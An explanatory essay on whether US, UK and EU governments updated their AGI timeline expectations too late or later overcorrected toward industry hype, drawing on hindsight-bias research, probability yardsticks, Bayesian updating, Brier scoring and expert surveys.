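# Did Governments Update on AGI Too Late, or Overcorrect Toward Hype?

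## The two charges against governments

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system at least as capable as a person across nearly all cognitive tasks. Over a decade of public statements, officials in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have greatly changed their expectations of when it might arrive. In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy, wrote in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that AGI was at least decades off. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, the EU's executive, told the Annual EU Budget Conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

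The two statements describe slightly different things. The Council was writing about a machine that matches a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, whereas von der Leyen's phrase "approach human reasoning" is looser, and she did not define it. Even so, a change from "decades" to "next year" within nine years needs explaining, and critics have offered two opposing explanations.

One charge is that officials raised their expectations of AGI later than the public evidence warranted. On this view, the steady gains from training larger and larger models were evidence from about 2020, and governments ignored it until 2023. Several of the people who make this charge have worked close to government or to the AI laboratories. James Phillips, a former adviser in 10 Downing Street, wrote in *Mind games*, an October 2023 article in The Spectator, that the AI researchers his team used to talk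 to at technology companies thought they were much closer to superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) than anyone was saying in public. A few months earlier, *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a report for the former politicians Tony Blair and William Hague, called the British state's existing approaches "poorly configured" for what was coming. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the charge against the United States as a prediction. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expected the country to seem "asleep at the wheel", as with Covid, until the government suddenly began to act.

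Phillips testified about what researchers told his team in private. That evidence counts against the officials who heard it but hardly at all against others, because it was not public. The public evidence was also easier to interpret in hindsight than at the time. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued early that bigger models would keep getting more intelligent, but conceded that the idea was unpopular and hard to prove in advance. Gill and Shepley (2023), in *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*, wanted ministers to do much more, but also pointed out that the British government had been paying attention to AI for some time and had issued guidance on its use in public services.

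The charge of hype is that officials later adopted industry expectations that the evidence did not support. Its best-known target is von der Leyen's sentence. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, made a freedom of information request about the sentence's sources and said they were statements by the chief executives of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI (Combs, 2025, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*). More than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw the remark (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*), and the number of signatories later passed 200. Two of the campaigners, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that such speculation costs taxpayers money, and also cited EU plans to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years. Hanna and Bender (2025), in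 *The Myth of AGI*, went further and called AGI a vague promise that helps technology companies collect private and public money while avoiding accountability.

This charge is partly about the source of a forecast and partly about its accuracy. An executive with a financial interest in a product may still be right about it. On accuracy, Salvaggio's *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) relied on a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is evidence of doubt in the field, though the question covered only one route to AGI and did not ask for a date. Progress in AI can also overtake critics of hype. In June 2026 more than 150 professors signed the Leiden Declaration, which warned governments especially against believing the hype about AI's mathematical abilities, according to The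 Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). Three months later OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

Both charges can be true, because they concern different dates and often different people. Suppose, for illustration, that the public evidence in 2021 justified a 15% chance of AGI by 2035, but an official put it at 1%. That official was too slow to update. Suppose also that the evidence in 2025 justified a 5% chance of AGI within a year, but the same official announced it as the expected outcome. The official would then have overcorrected toward hype, without having been any less wrong in 2021. The charges do contradict each other when they are made about the same statement, because a single estimate can't be both too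 low and too high.

The two charges may share a cause. When the National Science and Technology Council put AGI decades away, it was agreeing with what it called the consensus of "the private-sector expert community". Nine years later, the Commission also took its view from people in the private sector. If both statements were mistaken, one explanation for both would be that governments had little independent means of judging the question, so they repeated whatever the industry believed at the time.

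### How the definition moves the date

Part of the disagreement is over what AGI means. In 2016 the Council described it as AI as advanced as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender quote, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Neither definition is stricter in every respect, because OpenAI's requires autonomy and better-than-human performance but covers only most paid work. Other definitions have little in common with these. Salvaggio cites Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who defines AGI as a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million, and AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* mentions a reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that ties the term to $100 billion in profits.

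Much of the confusion comes from conflating generality (how many tasks a system can do) with capability (how well it does each one). Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* explains that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed separating the two in 2023. A chess computer is strong but narrow, while an early language model was weak but general, so someone who cares only about generality can say that AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says this in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. In the same article, Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term before the companies did, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need the entire internet to learn. In September 2026, Nvidia's head and OpenAI's president said that AGI had arrived or was close, and AGI Society noted that neither had named a definition or a test.

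The definition of AGI has a large effect on forecast dates. Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, has separate questions on the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. In 2026 the median forecast was September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one, about three years later.

Surveys of researchers show a much wider gap. The combined forecast of the 2,778 researchers in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the same survey's date for the "full automation of labor" was 2116. One would expect the two dates to be closer, since jobs consist of tasks. A minister could have cited the same survey to argue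 for either urgency or calm.

### Language models, scaling and timelines

Most of this argument is about large language models, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT. Developers train such a model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. After each guess, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that later guesses improve. To continue a sentence about chemistry or contract law well, a model has to learn some chemistry or law as well as grammar, and it can then do things nobody directly trained it to do.

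Scaling means building models with more parameters and training them on more text with more computing power. Researchers found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as these grow, and they call these patterns scaling laws. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that scaling gave governments advance notice, because regulators could see which companies were building the largest models by following scarce resources such as computing power, and could roughly predict what a new model would be able to do. If that is right, it is the best support for the charge that governments updated too late.

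The scaling laws, though, directly measure error at predicting text. Concluding that a system will be able to do an accountant's job takes a further inference, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how far to trust it. Macon-Cooney and colleagues put the growth in computing power for training at a doubling roughly every six months. Ten years at that rate is twenty doublings, or 2²⁰, which is how they arrived at models with a million times more computing power. They added that the rate was unlikely to hold fully and that language models might not be the path to AGI at all.

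A timeline, in this field, is a forecast of when AGI or something like it will arrive. People usually quote a single year, which leaves out most of the forecast. In the researchers' survey, 2047 is when the probability reaches 50%. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the same forecast gave a 25% chance by the early 2030s, and individual answers ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years away. An official who read "2047" as "nothing before the 2040s" would have misread the forecast badly, as would one who took the 25% to mean that AGI was due in 2032.

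### Belief, public statement and preparation

Critics on both sides tend not to distinguish between what officials believed, what they said in public and what they prepared for. Phillips describes what officials believed. His team in Downing Street grew increasingly worried by what researchers told them, though the government's publications did not necessarily show it. Von der Leyen's sentence was a public statement, made in passing in a speech about the EU's long-term budget. Because 90% of that budget is allocated from the start, she used AI as an example of why the next one should be more flexible. When the scientists objected, a Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that it was not predicting human-level AI the following year, and that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios". That is a fair description of the speech as a whole, but it does not fit her sentence about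 AI well, because the sentence included the words "we expect".

A government can sensibly prepare for something it thinks unlikely, which is why states keep vaccine stocks and armies. Such a possibility is a planning assumption and should not be counted as a failed forecast if the event does not occur. It is also common for governments to predict an event without preparing for it. Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary until 2025, predicted AGI before the 2029 election. The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026) quotes Harry Law, a former Google DeepMind researcher, as saying that a government which really believed AGI was coming before the end of the decade "would be treating it like a national emergency".

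Law's inference assumes that a government holds a single view. In the same article, two of Kyle's cabinet colleagues complain that an away-day in July 2025 included a session on AI at all. A minister may believe something that the finance ministry does not, or may not know how to act on that belief. Money and staff are therefore a better guide to preparation than anyone's predictions. Britain had by then put several hundred million pounds into testing AI systems for dangerous abilities. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that, fourteen months after von der Leyen's speech, the Commission responded to a series of AI risks with a new team of 38 officials.

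How well a statement reflects a government's position depends on who had to approve it. A published strategy is the strongest evidence, because departments negotiate the wording and the government as a whole is then responsible for it. The 2016 White House document is close to this type, since an interagency subcommittee wrote it and a senior committee endorsed it. The European Commission's AI Continent plan is too. Shrishak and Birhane point out that in the plan the Commission expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". That phrase attracted less attention than von der Leyen's speech but is arguably better evidence of the Commission's position. A leader's speech is authoritative but leaves very little room for qualification, and the speaker chooses each example to serve some other argument.

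A parliamentary committee's report gives the views of its members, and the government responds separately and may disagree. Witnesses who testify to a committee give their own views or those of the people they represent. When Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative for the 2023 AI safety summit, told a House of Commons committee that the technology stood at an "inflection point", he was explaining the government's reasoning. Some official papers come with a disclaimer. In October 2023 Downing Street published scenarios for AI up to 2030 but stressed that the contents were not government policy, according to City AM's *No10: We can't rule out AI posing 'existential threat' to humanity*. Such a paper is good evidence of what officials had considered, though it provides almost no evidence of what they expected.

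Interviews with advisers are the least official evidence. Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI, discussed AGI with the journalist Ezra Klein in early 2025, after leaving the White House. A former adviser can be franker than any official strategy, and so may be the best source on what people in the White House believed. But nobody else had to agree to his wording, and the meaning of a term can shift in conversation. Salvaggio found that the meaning of AGI shifted during that interview from a system that does "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer" to systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs.

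## How to judge an official forecast without hindsight

Anyone who reads the White House's 2016 forecast that AGI was decades away now knows about later developments, such as ChatGPT, that the officials who wrote it did not. Readers find this knowledge very hard to set aside, and those who try usually fail without noticing. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias matters most for the charge that governments updated too late, because that charge depends on what officials should have foreseen.

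### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave the classic demonstration of hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave students a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four ways it might have ended. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the endings as true. Each of these groups read a different ending, so three of them received false information. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account.

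Students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. False endings had a similar effect. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who believed it had happened. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with 24 reported endings in total. Each ending seemed more probable to the students who had been told of it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

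Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. One fact in the account was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. One set of students rated its relevance 4.28 on a seven-point scale when they did not know the ending and 5.78 when they thought the British had won. The early scaling results may have gained importance in the same way. They now look like the main AI news of 2020, but an official at the time had to pick them out from a lot of other AI news, some of which suggested slower progress.

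In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome of an event and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The instruction made little difference, and they still overrated the outcome's likelihood by 9.2 points. In a third, students who knew the outcome guessed how students who did not know it had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. A critic judging a past official faces a similar task.

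People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Of the students asked to recall their estimates three to six months later, 84% tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A dated document is therefore much better evidence of what an official expected than the official's memory, and the same applies to advisers who recall having predicted what happened.

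Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (*Hindsight Bias*, 2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect. The size of the bias in this set-up is therefore uncertain. The wider evidence for the bias is stronger. According to Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), researchers have found it in many other experiments and in real-world settings. He adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might.

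One way to judge a forecast without hindsight is to ask whether the opposite outcome would have seemed predictable from the same information, as a CIA (1999) chapter on reviewing intelligence failures recommends. Suppose larger language models had stopped improving in 2021. Plenty of people would have called that foreseeable, since even Gwern, who argued for scaling, conceded that scaling was an unpopular idea. If either outcome would have looked predictable afterwards, the evidence at the time can't have been decisive.

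A fair judgment should still use some of what has been learned since, however. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. If someone draws two of each and then a third blue ball, they should raise their estimate of the share of blue balls. Similarly, the later success of scaling is good evidence that the argument for it was correct, but much weaker evidence that a careful reader in 2020 should have been convinced.

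### Five tests for an official forecast

A fair verdict on an official forecast depends on the answers to five questions:

1. What exactly did the official claim, for what date and with what probability?
2. What evidence was public on that date?
3. What were other forecasters saying then?
4. What happened?
5. Was the preparation right, given the stakes?

Hindsight is needed only to establish what happened. Comparing an official forecast with others made at the time helps keep hindsight out of the judgment, because the other forecasters didn't know the outcome either. If an official agreed with the best forecasters of the day and all of them were wrong, the error is weak evidence of poor judgment. But agreement doesn't fully excuse the official, because a government that merely repeats a consensus has not checked it.

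### Vague words and the UK probability yardstick

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office responsible, tells the story in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*. Kent took the phrase to mean about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to Andrew and Michael Mauboussin (2018) in the Harvard Business Review.

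British intelligence analysts now use a fixed vocabulary to avoid this. Military analysts developed it in the early 2000s, and Defence Intelligence (2023) explained it to the public when people asked about the wording of its updates on the war in Ukraine. The current version appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025):

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
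| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The gaps between the bands are deliberate. Defence Intelligence explains that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. Separately from probability, analysts also rate their confidence in a judgment as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how quickly the situation is changing. An analyst might give AGI within ten years a 30% probability with low confidence, meaning new information could easily change the figure.

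Some of the phrases are easy to misread. In ordinary English a "realistic possibility" could be one chance in ten, but on the yardstick it is nearly an even chance. The yardstick also excludes words such as "might", because they suggest a judgment without stating it. Similarly, an official who says that AGI is coming "soon" has given neither a date nor a probability, so nobody can show that the statement was wrong.

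A forecast can also fail this test if its probability or its terms are unclear. Von der Leyen gave a date, but her word "expect" has no agreed probability. If it means "likely", she was claiming something like 55% to 75%, though that is a critic's reading and she could reject it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did better when it judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks were "unlikely to 2027". This forecast has a date and a yardstick word, but readers must still decide what counts as "advanced". That problem is worse in an earlier NCSC assessment, which judged "more advanced uses" of AI in cyber operations unlikely before 2025. The date has passed, but marking the forecast still requires deciding which uses it covered.

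### How far new evidence should move a forecast

An official can respond to evidence and still be slow to do so. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how large a revision should be. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

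The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose an official gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. A laboratory then announces that a new model has passed a difficult test. The official thinks there was a 60% chance of such a result by now if AGI is less than ten years away, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so the odds triple from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the likelihood ratio of a real AI result, and people disagree widely about it.

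A colleague who started at 1% and accepted the same ratio would move from odds of 1 to 99 to 3 to 99, or about 3%. Both officials would have updated correctly, though one would now sound alarmed and the other unconcerned. A low estimate therefore doesn't by itself show that an official updated too late. A critic has to show either that the starting point was unreasonable or that the official gave the new evidence too little weight.

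The same arithmetic shows how a forecast could overcorrect toward hype. Moving from 10% to 90% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 81, which is four results with a ratio of 3 each. But the ratios can be multiplied only if each result is still a surprise given the earlier ones. Much of the evidence on scaling came from a single trend. Someone who had already accepted that trend expected the next model to be better, and so learned fairly little when it was. Treating every new model as independent evidence would count the same trend several times.

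Forecasts by company executives are also hard to judge, because optimism attracts investors. Suppose the head of an AI company would have a 95% chance of saying AGI was near if it was, and an 80% chance of saying so if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so the statement should raise a 10% estimate that AGI is near only to about 12%. The statement deserves more weight if the executive has seen unreleased models, as may be the case. Much of the dispute over the Commission's sources is about how much more weight to give such statements.

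Fischhoff also used likelihood ratios to measure hindsight bias. The average ratio was about 2, meaning that learning of an outcome roughly doubled the odds the students gave it. As a rough illustration, a critic in 2026 might feel that the evidence available in 2020 justified a 25% chance of AGI by 2035. If hindsight has doubled the critic's odds, the figure without it would be about 14%. The students' average can't be applied to any particular critic, but an error of that size would be enough to make a defensible official estimate look like a blunder.

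### Scoring a forecast once the outcome is known

The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In the version now common for yes-or-no questions, the score is the average squared difference between a person's forecasts and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Brier's original version, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large.

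Here is how a 5% forecast and a 40% forecast of the same event compare:

| | 5% forecast | 40% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The event occurs | (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 | (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| The event does not occur | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 | (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 |

If the event occurs, the 40% forecast scores much better, even though it also implied that the event probably wouldn't happen. If the event does not occur, the 5% forecast scores better, but by a smaller margin. On average, the 5% forecast scores better when the true chance is below 22.5%, the midpoint between the two, and the 40% forecast scores better above that.

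The score also rewards honesty, which was Brier's main reason for proposing it. He wanted a system that forecasters could not play by announcing something other than what they believed. If the true probability is q and the forecaster announces p, the average score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the term (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q, so overstating or understating the probability makes the expected score worse.

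A score means little without something to compare it with. Brier gave an example of ten forecasts in which it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's scale, where lower is better, whereas announcing a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. AGI has no such historical frequency, so the natural comparison is with other people's forecasts from the same date.

Even a good comparison can't show who was well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, events they give a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time, and so on. This is a property of a long series of forecasts, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look foolish when one of the 5% events happens. Fischhoff's example is nuclear war. If someone claims that there was a 7% chance of one in the 1960s, nobody can prove the claim wrong, because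 the absence of a war rules out only an estimate of 100%.

A single outcome is still evidence. If the event occurs, the likelihood ratio favours the 40% forecaster over the 5% forecaster by 8 to 1 (0.40/0.05). If it does not occur, the ratio favours the 5% forecaster by only about 1.6 to 1 (0.95/0.60). The failure of AGI to arrive by a given date would therefore do very little to discredit someone who had given it a 40% chance, though it would count much more against someone who had given it 90%.

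Brier's data show why a series of forecasts is a better test than a single one. Across 85 rain forecasts, it rained more often when forecasters gave higher probabilities, but only about half the time when they gave at least 80%. One day's weather could not have revealed this overconfidence. Governments seldom publish enough AI forecasts for such a check, although a House of Lords committee attached probability phrases to several predictions in February 2024.

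### When to prepare for something unlikely

We want a government to make good decisions as well as accurate forecasts. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such decisions, the cost-loss rule. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) describes someone who can pay a cost C for protection against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L. If the probability of the event is p, the expected loss without protection is p × L. Protection is worth paying for when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 10%.

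The rule assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. No government could be sure of that with AGI, so L should include only the loss that preparation would avoid.

Suppose a government could spend £2 billion on AI testing laboratories, emergency plans and expert staff, and thereby avoid £100 billion of damage if AGI arrived within ten years. The threshold is 2/100, or 2%. At a probability of 10%, the expected saving is £10 billion, five times the cost, so the government should prepare. On the yardstick, 10% is "highly unlikely". A minister could therefore tell Parliament that AGI within ten years was highly unlikely and ask for the £2 billion in the same speech without contradiction.

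When a government prepares for an event with a 10% chance of happening, the preparation will turn out to have been unnecessary nine times out of ten. The decision to prepare was still right given what the government knew, even if critics later call it a response to hype.

The rule has to be applied to each measure separately, and it won't justify all of them. If a further programme cost £20 billion and would avoid another £50 billion of damage, its threshold would be 40%, and a government that put AGI at 10% should reject it. A sceptic can object that the figure for L is a guess, and that the companies that supply optimistic timelines may also supply frightening damage estimates. This is a serious problem, because a large enough loss will justify spending on almost any probability, and it is a good reason to ask ministers for their estimates of avoidable loss as well as their timelines.

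A government may also have reason to prepare more readily than the basic rule suggests, because the rule minimises the average loss and a government may care more about avoiding a disastrous one. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considers a hazard that occurs on one day in thirty and costs a tenth of the potential loss to guard against. The average loss is lowest when false alarms occur on 8% of the days without the hazard, but keeping the largest total losses as small as possible requires a rate of 23%. These figures don't apply to the arrival of AGI, because the model concerns independent events that recur many times, but the general lesson that a cautious government will accept more false alarms still does.

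The usual vocabulary is too coarse for small probabilities. In the £2 billion example, a 1% chance of AGI would not justify the spending and a 4% chance would, but both count as a "remote chance" on the yardstick. The Brier score hardly separates them either. If AGI doesn't arrive, the two forecasts score 0.0001 and 0.0016, a difference too small to notice in almost any average.

Because the threshold for action can be so low, updating late and preparing late are different faults. Suppose the public evidence in 2020 justified a 10% chance of AGI within ten years, and the £2 billion programme was available. One official recognises the 10% at once but spends nothing until 2024, so preparation starts four years late despite the timely belief. Another official stays at 3% until 2023 but funds the programme in 2020, because 3% is still above the threshold. The second official's slowness to update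 leaves the country no less prepared.

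## 2016 to 2019: officials put AGI decades away

The White House's October 2016 report included a forecast about AGI and a judgment about how to prepare for it. The National Science and Technology Council produced the report in about five months. During that time, the White House science office co-hosted five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for information.

The Council gave its forecast of "at least decades" while contrasting general AI, its term for AGI, with narrow AI, which handles a specific area such as playing strategic games or recognising images. Narrow AI had made remarkable progress, but the Council saw a "broad chasm" between the two because decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little headway.

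President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, were more specific in the cover letter. They thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match the broad intelligence of humans within 20 years. This forecast is easier to judge because it has a date and implies a low probability. The 20 years run to October 2036, so the forecast is still unresolved.

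Much of the Council's caution came from the poor record of AI forecasting. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay humans at chess within a decade, but it took four decades. The Council also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which had put general AI within the next 20 years. These are good reasons to distrust predictions that AGI is near. But another review the Council cited found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, which is a reason to distrust late dates too, including the Council's own.

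The Council gave the range of expert opinion only in a footnote, as anywhere from 2030 to centuries away. The earliest date was 14 years away in 2016, which does not fit "at least decades".

A survey that the Council cited is also hard to reconcile with the cover letter. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. According to the Council's summary, half the respondents gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2040. To also agree with the letter that it was very unlikely by 2036, they would have had to assign about a third of their probability to the four years between. The Council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, and it may have been right to discount them. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about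 Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and suspected that experts who did not work on AGI would be more cautious.

### What the White House wanted to do about it

The Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI was already causing, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

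If this argument is right, a government expecting AGI in 2030 would have made the same plans for 2017 as one expecting it in 2100. The argument is fairly convincing for research on making AI systems reliable, which is useful whenever AGI arrives, but less so for measures needed only for very capable AI, such as emergency plans for losing control of a system. Those can take years to set up, so a government that took 2030 seriously would have wanted to start earlier than one expecting 2100.

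The Council also wanted the government to watch for signs that AGI was getting closer. It recommended that its AI subcommittee track milestones and report regularly to senior officials, that the government monitor progress abroad, and that companies warn officials when a milestone was likely to be reached soon. It noted that tracking progress would become harder if competition made the laboratories more secretive.

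Researchers at the workshops had suggested what to look for. Some expected narrow systems to broaden gradually until, for example, a single robot could do all the routine cleaning of a house. Others would have been impressed by a single method that did the work of several specialised ones. The technical challenge researchers mentioned most often was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to another. In the Council's example, a model that has learned to translate English into Spanish can then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian.

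Large language models later did most of this. A single model can translate between many languages and write verse in them. So from 2016 the American government had a written description of the kind of progress that should make it reconsider. This strengthens the case that officials who later saw such progress and did not respond were too late.

Obama also expected plenty of warning. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quotes his interview with Wired. He favoured looking for benchmarks that would show that general intelligence was approaching. If it came over "three decades, five decades", he said, future generations would be able to see it coming and work out what to do.

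### Two British committees

On 12 October 2016, the date on the White House report's cover letter, Britain's House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The committee explained that it had begun its inquiry after it asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy and the government could not produce one. This is better evidence that the government updated too late than anything the MPs wrote about AGI, because it suggests that ministers had no considered view of AI's progress to update.

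The committee gave no date for AGI. It wrote that general AI did not yet exist and that people still disagreed about whether it was possible and when it might arrive. It quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and others against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. It thought some of AI's more transformational effects might be decades away. The committee's interim chair, Tania Mathias, said AI had "some way to go" before it resembled Star Wars, according to a press notice in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

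The MPs thought it was too soon for sector-wide rules. They did want a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose duties would include advising on any regulation needed to limit the technology's progress. Their view of AGI was more open than the White House's and arguably fitted the evidence better, but it was too vague to disprove.

The House of Lords looked at the subject in more depth and was more dismissive of AGI. Its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (2018) heard from 57 witnesses and received 223 written submissions for *AI in the UK*. The committee defined AGI as a machine that has, or can convincingly simulate, all the intellectual capacities of a human being. Citing the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, it found "little to no progress" towards such a machine, and it limited its report to narrow AI except where it said otherwise. It wrote that many of the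 hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane".

A lack of progress so far is some evidence that a technology is far away, but weak evidence when nobody knows which approach will produce it. Some researchers at the White House workshops had expected AGI to come from narrow systems that slowly became less narrow. On that view, the rapid progress in narrow AI that the Lords described was progress towards AGI.

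The committee's practical advice has held up better than its view of AGI. It recommended that the government convene a global summit on norms for developing AI, and Britain held one five years later.

### What researchers expected in 2016

The best evidence of expert opinion at the time is a survey of machine-learning researchers from May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues) reported the survey's main results in May 2017, so the Lords could have used them but the White House could not.

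Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. They mainly asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is more demanding than the Council's general AI, which only had to match a person, so one would expect somewhat later dates.

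Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each respondent's three estimates and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years, by 2025. Walsh's separate survey gave similar results. Grace and colleagues report that its median dates for a 50% chance were 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists.

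Respondents disagreed widely around the average. Those with first degrees from Asia gave an even chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North America. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted a respondent's answer. An American official who asked only American-educated researchers would have heard a date around 2090.

The wording of the question also moved the answers by decades, according to the fuller results in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Some researchers were asked when there would be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence having arrived, and their median answer was 40 years away. Others were asked how likely it was to arrive within 40 years. Their median answer was 30%, although an answer consistent with the first group's would have been about 50%.

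Asking about jobs had a much larger effect. Some respondents considered several specific occupations and then estimated when machines would be able to do every job. Their median answers put this much later than the answers about tasks did, the same mismatch as in the 2023 survey:

| | Machines better at every task | Machines better at every job |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
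| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |

At 20 years, the two questions produced probabilities that differed by a factor of a thousand. People with a settled view of AGI would not answer this way, and a third of the respondents said they had thought only a little or very little about its timing. The "consensus" available to officials therefore depended partly on how the question was asked.

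### The missing early tail

"Decades" fairly described the middle of the researchers' forecast but left out the smaller chance that AGI would arrive much sooner. In the averaged forecast, that chance was 10% by 2025. A straight line between the two published points gives roughly 22% within 20 years.

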